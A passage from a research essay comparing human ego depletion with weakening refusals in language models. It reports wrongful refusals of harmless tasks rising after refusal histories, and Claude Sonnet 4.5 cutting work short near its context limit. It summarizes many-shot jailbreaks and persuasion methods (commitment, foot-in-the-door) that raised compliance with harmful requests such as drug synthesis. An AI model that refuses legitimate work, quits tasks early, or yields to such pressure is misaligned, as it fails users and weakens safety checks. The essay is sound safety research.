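In an experiment by Sun and colleagues that is closer to the question of depletion, a history of refusing made models more likely to refuse. They filled the agent's history with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave it a new harmful request. On their own benchmark, the seven models behaved safely 90% to 99% of the time after 20 refusals, compared with 58% to 92% after 20 ordinary tasks.

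The results on AgentHarm, the benchmark used in *When Refusals Fail*, were less consistent. The table shows them alongside the share of harmless tasks that each model wrongly refused. In each cell, the first figure is for an empty history and the second for a history of 20 refusals.

| Model | Safe behavior on AgentHarm | Harmless tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 94% | 0% → 14.8% |
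| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% → 92% | 0.6% → 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% → 73% | 0% → 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% → 22% | 0% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% → 82% | 0% → 6.8% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 74% → 64% | 15.7% → 20.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 74% → 81% | 0.8% → 1.8% |

Wrongful refusals rose in every model, from an average of 2.4% to 9.1%. In-context learning predicts this, because a model that picks up a pattern of refusing may apply it too widely. Depletion gives no obvious reason to expect it. In the two Llama models, safety on harmful tasks rose far more than wrongful refusals did, so these models didn't simply start refusing everything.

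Qwen3-30B's fall from 63% to 22% looks the most like depletion, but depletion should have hurt the model on both benchmarks, and a history of 20 refusals brought it to at least 90% on the other one. Sun and colleagues guess that the refusals probably confused the model. A simple version of in-context learning doesn't predict such a fall either, so somebody should try to replicate the result.

In this experiment, Sun and colleagues put the refusals into the history instead of having the models write them. A defender of depletion could therefore object that the models had only read refusals.

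#### Refusals as a defense

Researchers have used refusals as examples since at least 2023. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put one or two examples of refused requests before the user's message to defend against jailbreaks. Two examples reduced the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 60% to 4% on Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2. The defense was less effective against a type of jailbreak tailored to it, reducing the average success rate on three models from 65% to 40%.

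Wei and colleagues also found that Vicuna gave harmful answers 87% of the time with ten examples of compliance in the context, and 56% of the time when two refusals were placed before those examples. This roughly fits the Bayesian account, as does the smaller benefit that Anil and colleagues found against 205 examples of compliance.

### Models that refuse and later give in

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Salmani and Lewis's long conversations, in which models nearly always began with a safe reply and usually gave unsafe ones by the end. A model can give in after many refusals even if each one made it harder to persuade.

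Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 4% chance of complying with the first request, so the odds of compliance are 1 to 24. Each new message from the user doubles those odds, and each refusal in the context multiplies them by 0.8. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.6 per turn, and compliance becomes more likely than not after seven refusals. If the refusals had no effect, this would happen after five. To someone reading the conversation, the model would seem to wear out from refusing, although its refusals had actually delayed compliance.

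*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested models in five-turn conversations with a hostile simulated user. The share of conversations containing an unsafe answer rose over the five turns to 54.7%. But of the 29% that opened with a refusal, only 6.6% ever contained an unsafe answer, which implies a figure of about 74% for the rest.

That gap exaggerates the protective effect of an opening refusal. A conversation that opens with a refusal has only four more turns in which to go wrong, while the others have five. The requests that models refuse at once are also probably the most obviously harmful, so they may have been easier to refuse throughout. To measure the effect of the refusal itself, researchers have to choose which conversations begin with one.

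### One refusal before an opinion

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did control what came first. The study used nine commercial models and 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. Each model got the question in four ways:

- with nothing before it
- after a harmless factual question on the same topic
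- after an extreme request on a different topic, which the model was expected to refuse
- after an extreme version of the same question, which it was also expected to refuse

The extreme requests asked the model to rank every institution of a given kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool.

In five models, compliance was 12 to 31 percentage points lower after an unrelated refusal than when the model was asked directly. Compliance changed little in two others and rose in Claude Opus 5, from 27% to 44%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 6% to 16%.

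However, the results fit depletion better when refusing is compared with answering a harmless question, as in the two-task design used with people. Five of the nine models complied more often after the refusal than after the harmless question. GPT-5 mini complied 33% of the time after an unrelated refusal and 12% after a harmless question. For Opus 5, the figures were 44% and 11%.

But the harmless first question was on the same topic as the test question, while the refused first request was on a different one. Jordan notes that the study has no harmless question on an unrelated topic, so it can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of changing the subject. A moderate question may also seem more reasonable after an extreme one.

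Opus 5 often didn't fully refuse the extreme requests, either. When the requests were on the same topic as the test question, both judges labeled its first reply a clear refusal only 57.5% of the time, and some of the other replies gave much of the ranking. The unrelated condition used the same extreme requests, so it has the same problem.

Depletion also doesn't easily explain why the topic of the refused request mattered. All nine models complied more often after refusing an extreme version of the same question than after refusing an unrelated extreme request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. If refusing used up a general resource, both refusals should have had about the same effect.

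People show a similar pattern, called the door-in-the-face effect, in which refusing a large request makes them more likely to agree to a smaller one. According to Jordan, 50% of people in the original 1975 experiment agreed to the smaller request after refusing the large one, compared with 16.7% of those who got only the smaller request, and a preregistered replication in 2021 also found the effect. But the effect reverses if someone else makes the second request, unless the first person is still there. A depleted person should find it just as hard to refuse someone new, so the effect seems to depend on the social situation, such as a sense that the other person has compromised.

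The models usually declined Jordan's opinion questions because they would have been guessing, rather than because answering was dangerous. When Jordan instead used borderline requests from public tests of refusal, an earlier, unrelated refusal lowered compliance in every model with at least 20 usable requests. This result is better evidence about safety behavior, although the requests didn't include clearly harmful ones.

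### A two-task study for models

Researchers could test depletion in models more directly by adapting the design they use with people. One group of conversations would begin with 20 clearly harmful requests for the model to refuse. Another would begin with the same 20 requests, but the model would be told to do something neutral with each, such as identify its language. Both groups would have the same harmful text in their context, but the model would have refused requests only in the first. In a third group, the model would do 20 harmless tasks, to show whether the harmful text has an effect of its own.

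The researchers would add neutral text to make all the histories equally long. They would discard conversations in which the model failed to refuse or to do the neutral task, and report how many there were. If many of these came from one group, the researchers would also need to analyze the full data set. The user wouldn't argue or repeat a request, since persuasion could otherwise explain a change.

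Conversations would end with the same kind of test request, on a new topic. It should be about as extreme as the earlier requests, so that it doesn't seem mild by comparison. The best test requests would be ones the model refuses about half the time without any earlier conversation, because the refusal rate could then rise or fall. Some conversations should instead end with a harmless request that sounds suspicious, to detect wrongful refusals.

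To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55%, each group would need about

n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

conversations. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, as in the earlier formula for experiments with people. Ideally, each conversation in a group would end with a different request, because repeating the same few adds much less information. In Jordan's study, asking Opus 5 each of the 60 questions ten times instead of once reduced the margin of error only from 12.9 to 8.6 points.

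The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the refusing group, compared with the group that did neutral work on the same requests.

| Hypothesis | Harmful test requests | Harmless test requests | Histories with more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Fewer refusals | No increase in refusals | The difference grows |
| Learning from the context | More refusals | More refusals, if the model applies the pattern too widely | The difference grows, then may level off |
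| Length alone | No difference | No difference | No difference, though both groups may change |

The existing evidence favors learning from the context in most models. The exceptions, especially Qwen3-30B and the two Opus models, are a good reason to run the experiment on many models and report each separately, since an average could hide opposite effects.

### Handing the transcript to another copy

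Even if the refusing group refused less, this wouldn't show that refusing had used something up inside the model. If one copy of a model refused 100 harmful requests in a row, an engineer could give the complete transcript to a second copy, which had never refused anything, and send both the same new request.

The two copies have the same weights and the same context, so they assign the same probabilities to the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the first copy has become more likely to comply, so has the second. The second copy hasn't refused anything, so the cause must be in the text. Deleting the transcript would return the first copy to its original behavior without any rest.

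For this to work, the transcript has to be complete, including any private reasoning the first copy wrote out that is still in its context. The software may have stored intermediate calculations from earlier in the conversation to save time, but the second copy can recompute them from the text.

This also answers the objection that the models in Sun and colleagues' experiment had only read refusals. If a model had written the same refusals word for word, its next reply would have the same probabilities. The objection matters only because a model might have worded its own refusals differently. Wei and colleagues likewise had Vicuna write the refusals shown to Llama 2 and GPT-4, and both became harder to jailbreak.

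A pharmacist who reads a full record of her colleague's shift may find the doctor's arguments convincing, so persuasion can carry over in writing. But reading about the angry phone calls won't make her as tired as the colleague who spent eight hours answering them.

Joshua Ackerman and colleagues reported in 2009 that imagining someone else's self-control can have some of this effect. People who put themselves in the place of a hungry waiter, who had to serve food he wasn't allowed to eat, were later willing to spend more on consumer goods than people who just read the story. The study predates the large replications, which found little or no effect even when people exerted self-control themselves, so the result needs a large preregistered replication before anyone can rely on it. Even if the effect is real, someone who imagines being the waiter does mental work of their own and won't end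 up in exactly his state, whereas the second copy of the model does end up in the same state as the first.

### Commitment and the foot in the door

The effect of past replies on a model may resemble commitment, people's tendency to stay consistent with what they have already said or done, more than it resembles depletion. Under commitment, refusing once makes another refusal more likely, and agreeing once makes agreeing again more likely. Under depletion, refusing once makes another refusal less likely.

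Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect in 1966. In one, they asked householders to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. About half agreed if they had earlier answered a few questions by telephone, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who received only the large request. Fennis and colleagues later argued that answering the small request depletes people's willpower, but the usual explanation is that people who have agreed once come to see themselves as helpful, or want to be consistent.

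Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried the technique on GPT-4o-mini. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly to call the user a jerk, and 100% of the time when it had first called the user a bozo, a milder insult. This was a preliminary study of one small model, and insulting a user who asks for it does little harm.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then asked three newer models, all of which reason before answering, to help make regulated drugs. With the commitment technique, in which the model first answers an easier request of the same kind, compliance rose from 47% to 83%. Across all seven persuasion techniques, it rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, so commitment had an unusually large effect. The researchers warn against treating this as a general ranking, because the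 results depend heavily on how they worded each technique.

No exchange preceded the direct request, so any previous answer might have raised compliance. Jordan's results make this less likely, because answering a harmless factual question beforehand made all nine models less willing to give the opinion. The earlier answer probably has to resemble the later request to raise compliance, although the two studies used very different requests.

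Jordan also compares earlier compliance with earlier refusal in the same version of GPT-5 mini. In Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, having complied with an easier request raised the share of drug requests that the model didn't refuse from 33% to 66%. In Jordan's study, having refused an extreme version of the question raised compliance by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. The two studies used different requests, but earlier compliance seems to have weakened this model's later refusals much more than earlier refusal did.

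A small exception might also weaken the pharmacist's later refusals more than a series of refusals would. Suppose she had released a mild painkiller earlier in her shift, before the second signature arrived. The doctor could then ask why she won't do the same now, and she would have to explain the difference. For a chatbot, the first partial concession may likewise be a better warning sign than the number of refusals.

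## Whether the two share a mechanism

Past refusals seem to make most models more likely to refuse again, which is the opposite of what depletion predicts. But people and models might still share another mechanism, such as a habit gradually overriding a goal.

### What counts as the same mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr described information processing at three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A sundial and a clock both solve the problem of telling the time, but they use different procedures. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch use the same procedure, counting regular movements, but have different parts.

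Systems that solve the same problem can fail for different reasons. Neither a sundial nor an unwound clock will tell the time at midnight, but winding helps only the clock. If people's self-control and models' refusals failed through the same mechanism, a remedy for one would be worth trying on the other. There would be less reason to expect that remedy to work if the two only faced the same problem.

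The brain runs on nerve cells and AI models run on computer chips, but some researchers still see a resemblance between the brain and the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *The neuroscience of transformers* offers the speculative hypothesis that a token corresponds to the activity of a small column of the brain's cortex, and that the part of a transformer that updates the token corresponds to the circuit inside that column. *Brain-AI convergence* places the main parallels in the procedures both systems use, such as combining information over time and learning by correcting errors in their predictions.

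These parallels may be real, but they concern how the two systems process information and learn. They give no reason to expect that an hour of hard work would make a model worse at the next task.

### A goal held against a stronger habit

The best argument for a shared mechanism has three premises, each of which has to be true of both people and models:

1. Self-control in a person and refusal in a model both require holding a goal against a stronger habit.
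2. Success depends on the strength of the goal relative to the habit.
3. The goal loses strength as time passes or text builds up.

For people, the first two premises come from an influential theory of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed that this region maintains patterns of activity that represent goals. The resulting signals to the rest of the brain favor a weak but appropriate response over a stronger, habitual one.

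Their example is a visitor to England about to cross a street. In most countries, people look left first, but in England they should look right. The visitor will look right as long as he keeps in mind where he is. If that activity in the prefrontal cortex subsides, he will probably look left again.

The Stroop task works the same way, with reading as the habit and naming the color as the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading has a strength of 3 and color naming a strength of 1. If the goal adds 4 to color naming, color naming wins by 5 to 3. If the goal adds only 2.5, color naming still wins, by 3.5 to 3. If it adds 1.5, reading wins by 3 to 2.5. The goal can therefore lose more than a third of its strength without changing the answer, but a small further loss reverses it.

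Miller and Cohen cite evidence that people with damage to the front of the brain have trouble with the Stroop task, especially when the instructions change often. In a card-sorting test, these patients learn the first rule easily but can't adapt when the rule changes.

The third premise has less support, even for people. The visitor looks the wrong way because he has stopped thinking about being in England, which is more like forgetting than depletion. The example doesn't imply that looking right at ten crossings makes the eleventh harder. According to the theory, repetition instead strengthens the new response until it becomes automatic.

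Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, explain why cognitive control has limits. They picture each task as a well in a landscape and the brain's current state as a ball. A deep well keeps the ball in place despite distractions, but makes it harder to move to another well when the task changes. In simulations, shallower wells led to more reward when tasks changed often. Concentration may therefore be limited because the limit makes it easier to switch tasks.

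This limit would be the same throughout the day. It could help explain why a person is easily distracted, but a decline in self-control after effort would need another cause.

#### The Stroop test on language models

In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop task. They showed the models images of up to 40 words and asked for either the words or their colors.

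When the colors didn't match the words, GPT-4o named 91% of the colors correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports 22% for lists of 20. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76% right in lists of 20 and 24% in lists of 40. People stay at about 95% in tests lasting up to an hour.

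Some reports give lower figures. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) puts GPT-4o's accuracy at 1% for lists of 20 and 40. That figure probably comes from lists that mixed matching and mismatched colors. EurekAlert! reports that accuracy on the mismatched words in those lists fell to nearly zero.

According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, models in the comparison conditions remained excellent at naming colors that matched the words and almost perfect at reading, even in long lists. Dolan reports that they were also nearly perfect when strings of the letter X replaced the words. So the models could see the colors and get through a long list, and they failed only when a long list also required them to override reading.

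This supports all three premises for those models on that task. But people don't show the same decline. GPT-4o had lost much of its accuracy after ten words, while people lose very little in an hour. People and the models both have difficulty naming a mismatched color, but only the models' accuracy collapses over a long list, which is the part that would resemble depletion.

The collapse may not come from a fading goal, either. If accuracy means the share of words answered correctly, the number of correct answers hardly changed with list length. GPT-4o gave about 4.6 in lists of 5 words, 5.7 in lists of 10, 4.4 in lists of 20 and 6 in lists of 40. This would happen if the model named the first few colors, then switched to reading the words and kept reading them.

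In-context learning could produce that pattern. Once the model has written "red" for a word printed in blue, its context contains an example of reading the word, and each further mistake adds another. Researchers could check this by replacing the first mistake with the correct color and letting the model continue. Claude's results fit this explanation less well. It gave about 15 correct answers in lists of 20 but only about 10 in lists of 40, so a longer list must have made the task harder from early on.

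All these models are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. TechRadar reports that smaller tests in September 2025 found only slight improvements in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

The paper's conclusion that attention in transformers is "fundamentally limited" at resolving such conflicts is too strong, because Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists reliably with more training data. GPT-5 could also do the task perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel regards that as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision so they can't read the words. This is a fair point about what the test measures, but it doesn't matter to a user who only needs the right colors.

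#### Newer tests of control

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with data from people. On the Stroop task, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when the word and the color conflicted, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The models gave the written word instead of the color in 38% of conflicting trials, and people did so in 4%. The gap was smaller in larger models.

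A text-only version has to replace the ink with a written label, so the model chooses between two pieces of text. Some errors may come from confusion about which one the question refers to. The study also didn't test whether performance gets worse on longer lists.

Two of the other tasks suggest that models aren't generally bad at overriding a response. In one, they had to identify the direction of an arrow surrounded by arrows pointing the other way. The conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. In a go/no-go task like the one in Dang's 2025 replication, models responded on 25% of the trials where they should have held back, compared with 21% for people, which could also easily be a chance difference.

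Models and people may make different mistakes even when they show the same effect. In another task, models and people had to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. Both were more likely to wrongly say yes when the letter matched one in a nearby but incorrect position. But models also said yes to 33% of the letters that matched nothing relevant, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect doesn't establish that models and people share a mechanism.

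Conflict between an instruction and a habit also affects models when the task involves only word meanings. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a Stroop-style test of whether a model can override a word's usual meaning. In four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, the usual meaning interfered in 71% to 95% of cases.

A bigger difference between people and models may be what happens to the goal itself. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models could repeat 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. On the card-sorting test, however, all the models scored well below the 70% to 80% typical of people. Two models that reason before answering did better at ignoring distracting letters but not at sorting cards.

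A visitor to London who looks left before crossing the street may have briefly forgotten that he is in England. When a model ignores an instruction, the instruction is still in its context word for word. Reminding the model therefore repeats information it already has, which makes it a different kind of remedy from reminding the visitor, even if both help.

#### Whether refusing is itself the habit

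In the Stroop task, the habitual response is clear, but it is less clear whether a model's habit is to comply or to refuse. A model learns to be helpful from a huge number of ordinary requests, so complying could be the habit and refusing the exception that a rule requires.

But safety training also works by repetition, changing the weights until the model refuses harmful requests without any reminder in the context. The equivalent in Miller and Cohen's example would be a person who has lived in London for years and looks right before crossing the street without thinking about it.

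If refusing is the model's habit, many-shot jailbreaking works in the opposite direction from a lapse of willpower. When a person gives in and eats a cookie, a habit overrides a goal. In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples of compliance are temporary information in the context, and they override the trained habit of refusing.

The theory fits written instructions better. Li and colleagues told a model to reply in French, though its training had not made French the usual answer to a question in English. The model had to follow the instruction against a stronger tendency, which is a reasonable parallel to the Stroop task, and it gradually stopped doing so.

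Safety behavior can depend on both training and written instructions. Claude Opus 5 handled most conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately without a system prompt, and more of them with one. The goal-maintenance theory is more likely to apply to the improvement from the system prompt than to the behavior the model showed without it.

The human case is mixed as well. For an experienced pharmacist, asking for a second signature is probably routine and takes no self-control on an ordinary day. She needs self-control only when a doctor makes asking unpleasant.

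### A state that effort lowers and rest restores

The main argument against a shared mechanism is that depletion requires a state that effort lowers and rest restores, and a language model has nowhere to store such a state.

The premise about people clearly holds for the resource model, where the state is the remaining supply of willpower. The competing explanations differ on whether rest is necessary, but in all of them something carries over in the person from the first task to the second.

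The premise about models also holds up. A paper on brain development and AI, *Neurodevelopment as blueprint*, places all of a transformer's memory in its weights and in cached calculations, which the software can recompute from the text. Only the context changes during a conversation, and it grows by the same amount whether the model translates a recipe or writes a refusal of the same length.

A model works from the same text whether the user replies after a second or a week, unless the software adds the date or removes old messages. In a person, a week would change almost everything that could plausibly cause fatigue.

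Attention in a model may be limited too. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers to detect whether a letter matched the one N places earlier. With training, the models learned to attend to the right position. As N increased, attention spread over more positions and performance fell. Gong and Zhang suggest that the spreading might have caused the drop in performance.

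A model's attention is limited, but it doesn't run down with use. The model divides 100% of its attention when it writes the first token and again when it writes the ten-thousandth, and it can't save or borrow attention between tokens.

If the software removes the filler that was diluting an instruction's share of attention, the share returns to its old level at the next token. A person who has worked for eight hours, however, still needs time to recover after the work stops.

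The brain has slower processes that could carry fatigue from one task to another. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, contrasts attention in a transformer with the way activity spreads through human memory. Transformer attention is a fixed computation over the text, while the human process feeds back on itself, includes random variation and responds to chemicals that adjust the activity of nerve cells. Levels of these chemicals can remain changed after a task ends, although this doesn't show that they cause depletion.

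A model with too much text in its context is more like a distracted person than a depleted one. Musslick and Cohen argue that people struggle to do two things at once because the tasks need the same representations in the brain, and they compare this with interference in artificial networks. De Langis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models' refusals weaken when they handle unrelated tasks at the same time. In both people and models, distraction ends when the competing task goes away.

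A context full of refusals lasts until somebody deletes it, so a defender of depletion in models could also argue that the text itself is the state that effort changes. But a second copy of the model given the same text would behave the same way without having refused anything. Past refusals also usually strengthen later ones, whereas depletion should weaken them.

### Whether people show an effect to share

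If ego depletion doesn't exist, the decline in models can't share its mechanism. This was a strong argument against a shared mechanism in 2021, after three large replications had found effects near zero. Dang's 2025 replication weakened it by finding an effect size of about 0.33 after 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work.

It is still a good argument against the popular form of the comparison, in which each refusal wears down a chatbot the way each resisted temptation supposedly wears down a person. The large studies have found a clear effect only after long effort and only between two similar tasks.

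The effects also differ in size. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the average share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply. To compare this with the human result, suppose that a model's tendency to reply safely is normally distributed across cases, and that a reply is safe whenever this tendency exceeds a fixed level. A decline of 0.33 standard deviations would then reduce the share of safe replies from 96% to about 92%. The drop to 49% corresponds to a decline of about 1.8 standard deviations.

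This conversion is rough, and different tasks can produce effects of different sizes even if they share a mechanism. But ordinary human fatigue gives no reason to expect such a steep drop within six replies. Repeated pressure from the user to answer is a more plausible cause, and the human equivalent would then be persuasion.

Even if willpower depletion is real in people, that wouldn't show that it shares a mechanism with the weakening of safety behavior in AI models. People and phones both do worse in extreme cold, but hypothermia has little in common with a weak battery. The 2025 result gives researchers something to compare with the models' decline, but they still have to show that both declines respond to the same causes and remedies.

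### Models that imitate tired people

People have written a great deal about willpower running out, whether or not it actually does. Many stories have characters who give in because they are too tired to keep arguing. A model that learned to predict such text might reproduce the pattern in a long conversation, even though nothing in the model had been depleted.

The possibility that a model imitates human fatigue doesn't depend on the human experiments. It requires only that people describe themselves and others as worn down. Imitation would not mean that the model and the person share a mechanism, but it could explain why the two look alike, and it could weaken a model's refusals as much as real fatigue would.

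#### Context anxiety

The best-known case of apparent tiredness in a model concerns unfinished work. In September 2025, Cognition described rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, to use Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) reports that the rebuild was needed partly because the model tracked the length of its own context and summarized its work aggressively near the end.

In *The model that learned to worry*, the blogger fischerafael also reports Cognition's finding that the model took shortcuts and ended tasks early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Its estimates of the space it had left were precise but consistently too low.

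Anthropic, which makes the model, found the same behavior and calls it "context anxiety" in *Scaling Managed Agents*. Despite the name, the evidence concerns what the model did and doesn't show that it felt anything.

Sonnet 4.5's behavior is closer to the conservation explanation than to the original resource model. It seems to have cut back because of an expected shortage, before it ran out of space, like the students who saved their strength in Muraven's ice-water experiment.

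Space in the context is also a real supply that shrinks with use. It is the closest thing in a language model to willpower as the resource model describes it, and an engineer can measure exactly how much is left, which nobody can do with willpower. However, rest doesn't restore it. People who saved their strength also did better on a later task, while a model that stops early may have no later task. A model that saves room to write a final summary would be a closer match to those people.

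The reports don't show that context anxiety affects refusals. A coding agent that ends its work early has become less thorough, but not necessarily more willing to do something harmful.

#### Tiredness or a deadline

Two details suggest that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't imitating tired people. First, it estimated how many tokens it had left, which a tired character in a story wouldn't do. Second, Cognition's fix was to turn on a version of the model with a limit of a million tokens. Raising the limit doesn't shorten the text the model has to process, so if the fix worked because the model had more room left, length itself wasn't the problem. Similarly, a tired student rushing the last question of an exam would slow down if given another hour.

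The model might therefore have been imitating people who are short of time, or it might have learned the behavior in later training, without any imitation. An agent that runs out of space before it finishes will often fail its task, so training that rewards finished tasks could teach a model to hurry near the limit. Kellogg guessed that Anthropic had trained the working habits of its own coding tool into the model.

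The behavior also changed between models. daniel-guooo notes in *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet* that context anxiety was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5. Both models presumably learned from much of the same human writing, so that writing doesn't determine the behavior, and later training can at least reduce it.

The remedies also suggest that the context's length alone was not the cause. Anthropic found that summarizing the earlier part of the work wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, even though this shortened the context. Clearing the context and starting a fresh agent, with notes on what remained to be done, worked better.

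None of this rules out imitation in conversations about harmful requests, where a model may have many stories of worn-down people to draw on. Researchers could test for imitation by taking long conversations in which a user keeps asking for something harmful and adding one sentence before the last request. The sentence would mention in one version that the assistant has just had a good night's sleep, and in another it would be about the weather and of the same length.

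If the model is imitating tired people, it should refuse more often after the sentence about sleep than after the other sentence. If both sentences increase refusals equally, the interruption probably matters more than the mention of rest. If neither does, the imitation explanation becomes much less plausible, although the model might be imitating people who have given in for reasons other than tiredness.

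### Comparing the declines

Incentives are especially hard to compare. Paying a tired person changes what she stands to gain from trying harder, whereas promising to pay a model adds a sentence to its context, and a sentence that offers no reward may work just as well. Anil and colleagues nearly eliminated harmful answers to many-shot prompts by adding warnings that offered no reward. So if a model behaved better after an offer of money, that would not show it had been holding back effort. Researchers would have to compare the offer with a plain reminder of the rule.

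The table keeps context anxiety separate from weaker refusals, because the two may have different causes.

| | People after long effort | Models' refusals in long contexts | Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Disputed: saving effort, lower motivation or changes in the brain | The text in the context, such as examples of compliance, filler or a user's pressure | Apparently the model's estimate of the space it has left |
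| Time course | Little or no effect after a few minutes; a modest one after 30 to 40 minutes | Depends on the text, not on hours; can appear in the first reply to a long prompt | Appears near the limit, or where the model wrongly places it |
| Recovery | Probably rest, though it isn't clear how much | Removing the text that causes the problem; a pause alone does nothing | Clearing the context; a summary wasn't enough |
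| Incentives | Often improve performance, at least for a while | Hard to separate from the effect of any added instruction | No direct test, but a higher limit helped |
| Spread to other tasks | Uncertain, because the 2025 study used two similar tasks | Varies: examples of compliance can spread to new topics, while filler can also harm ordinary work | Makes work less complete; no evidence that it weakens refusals |
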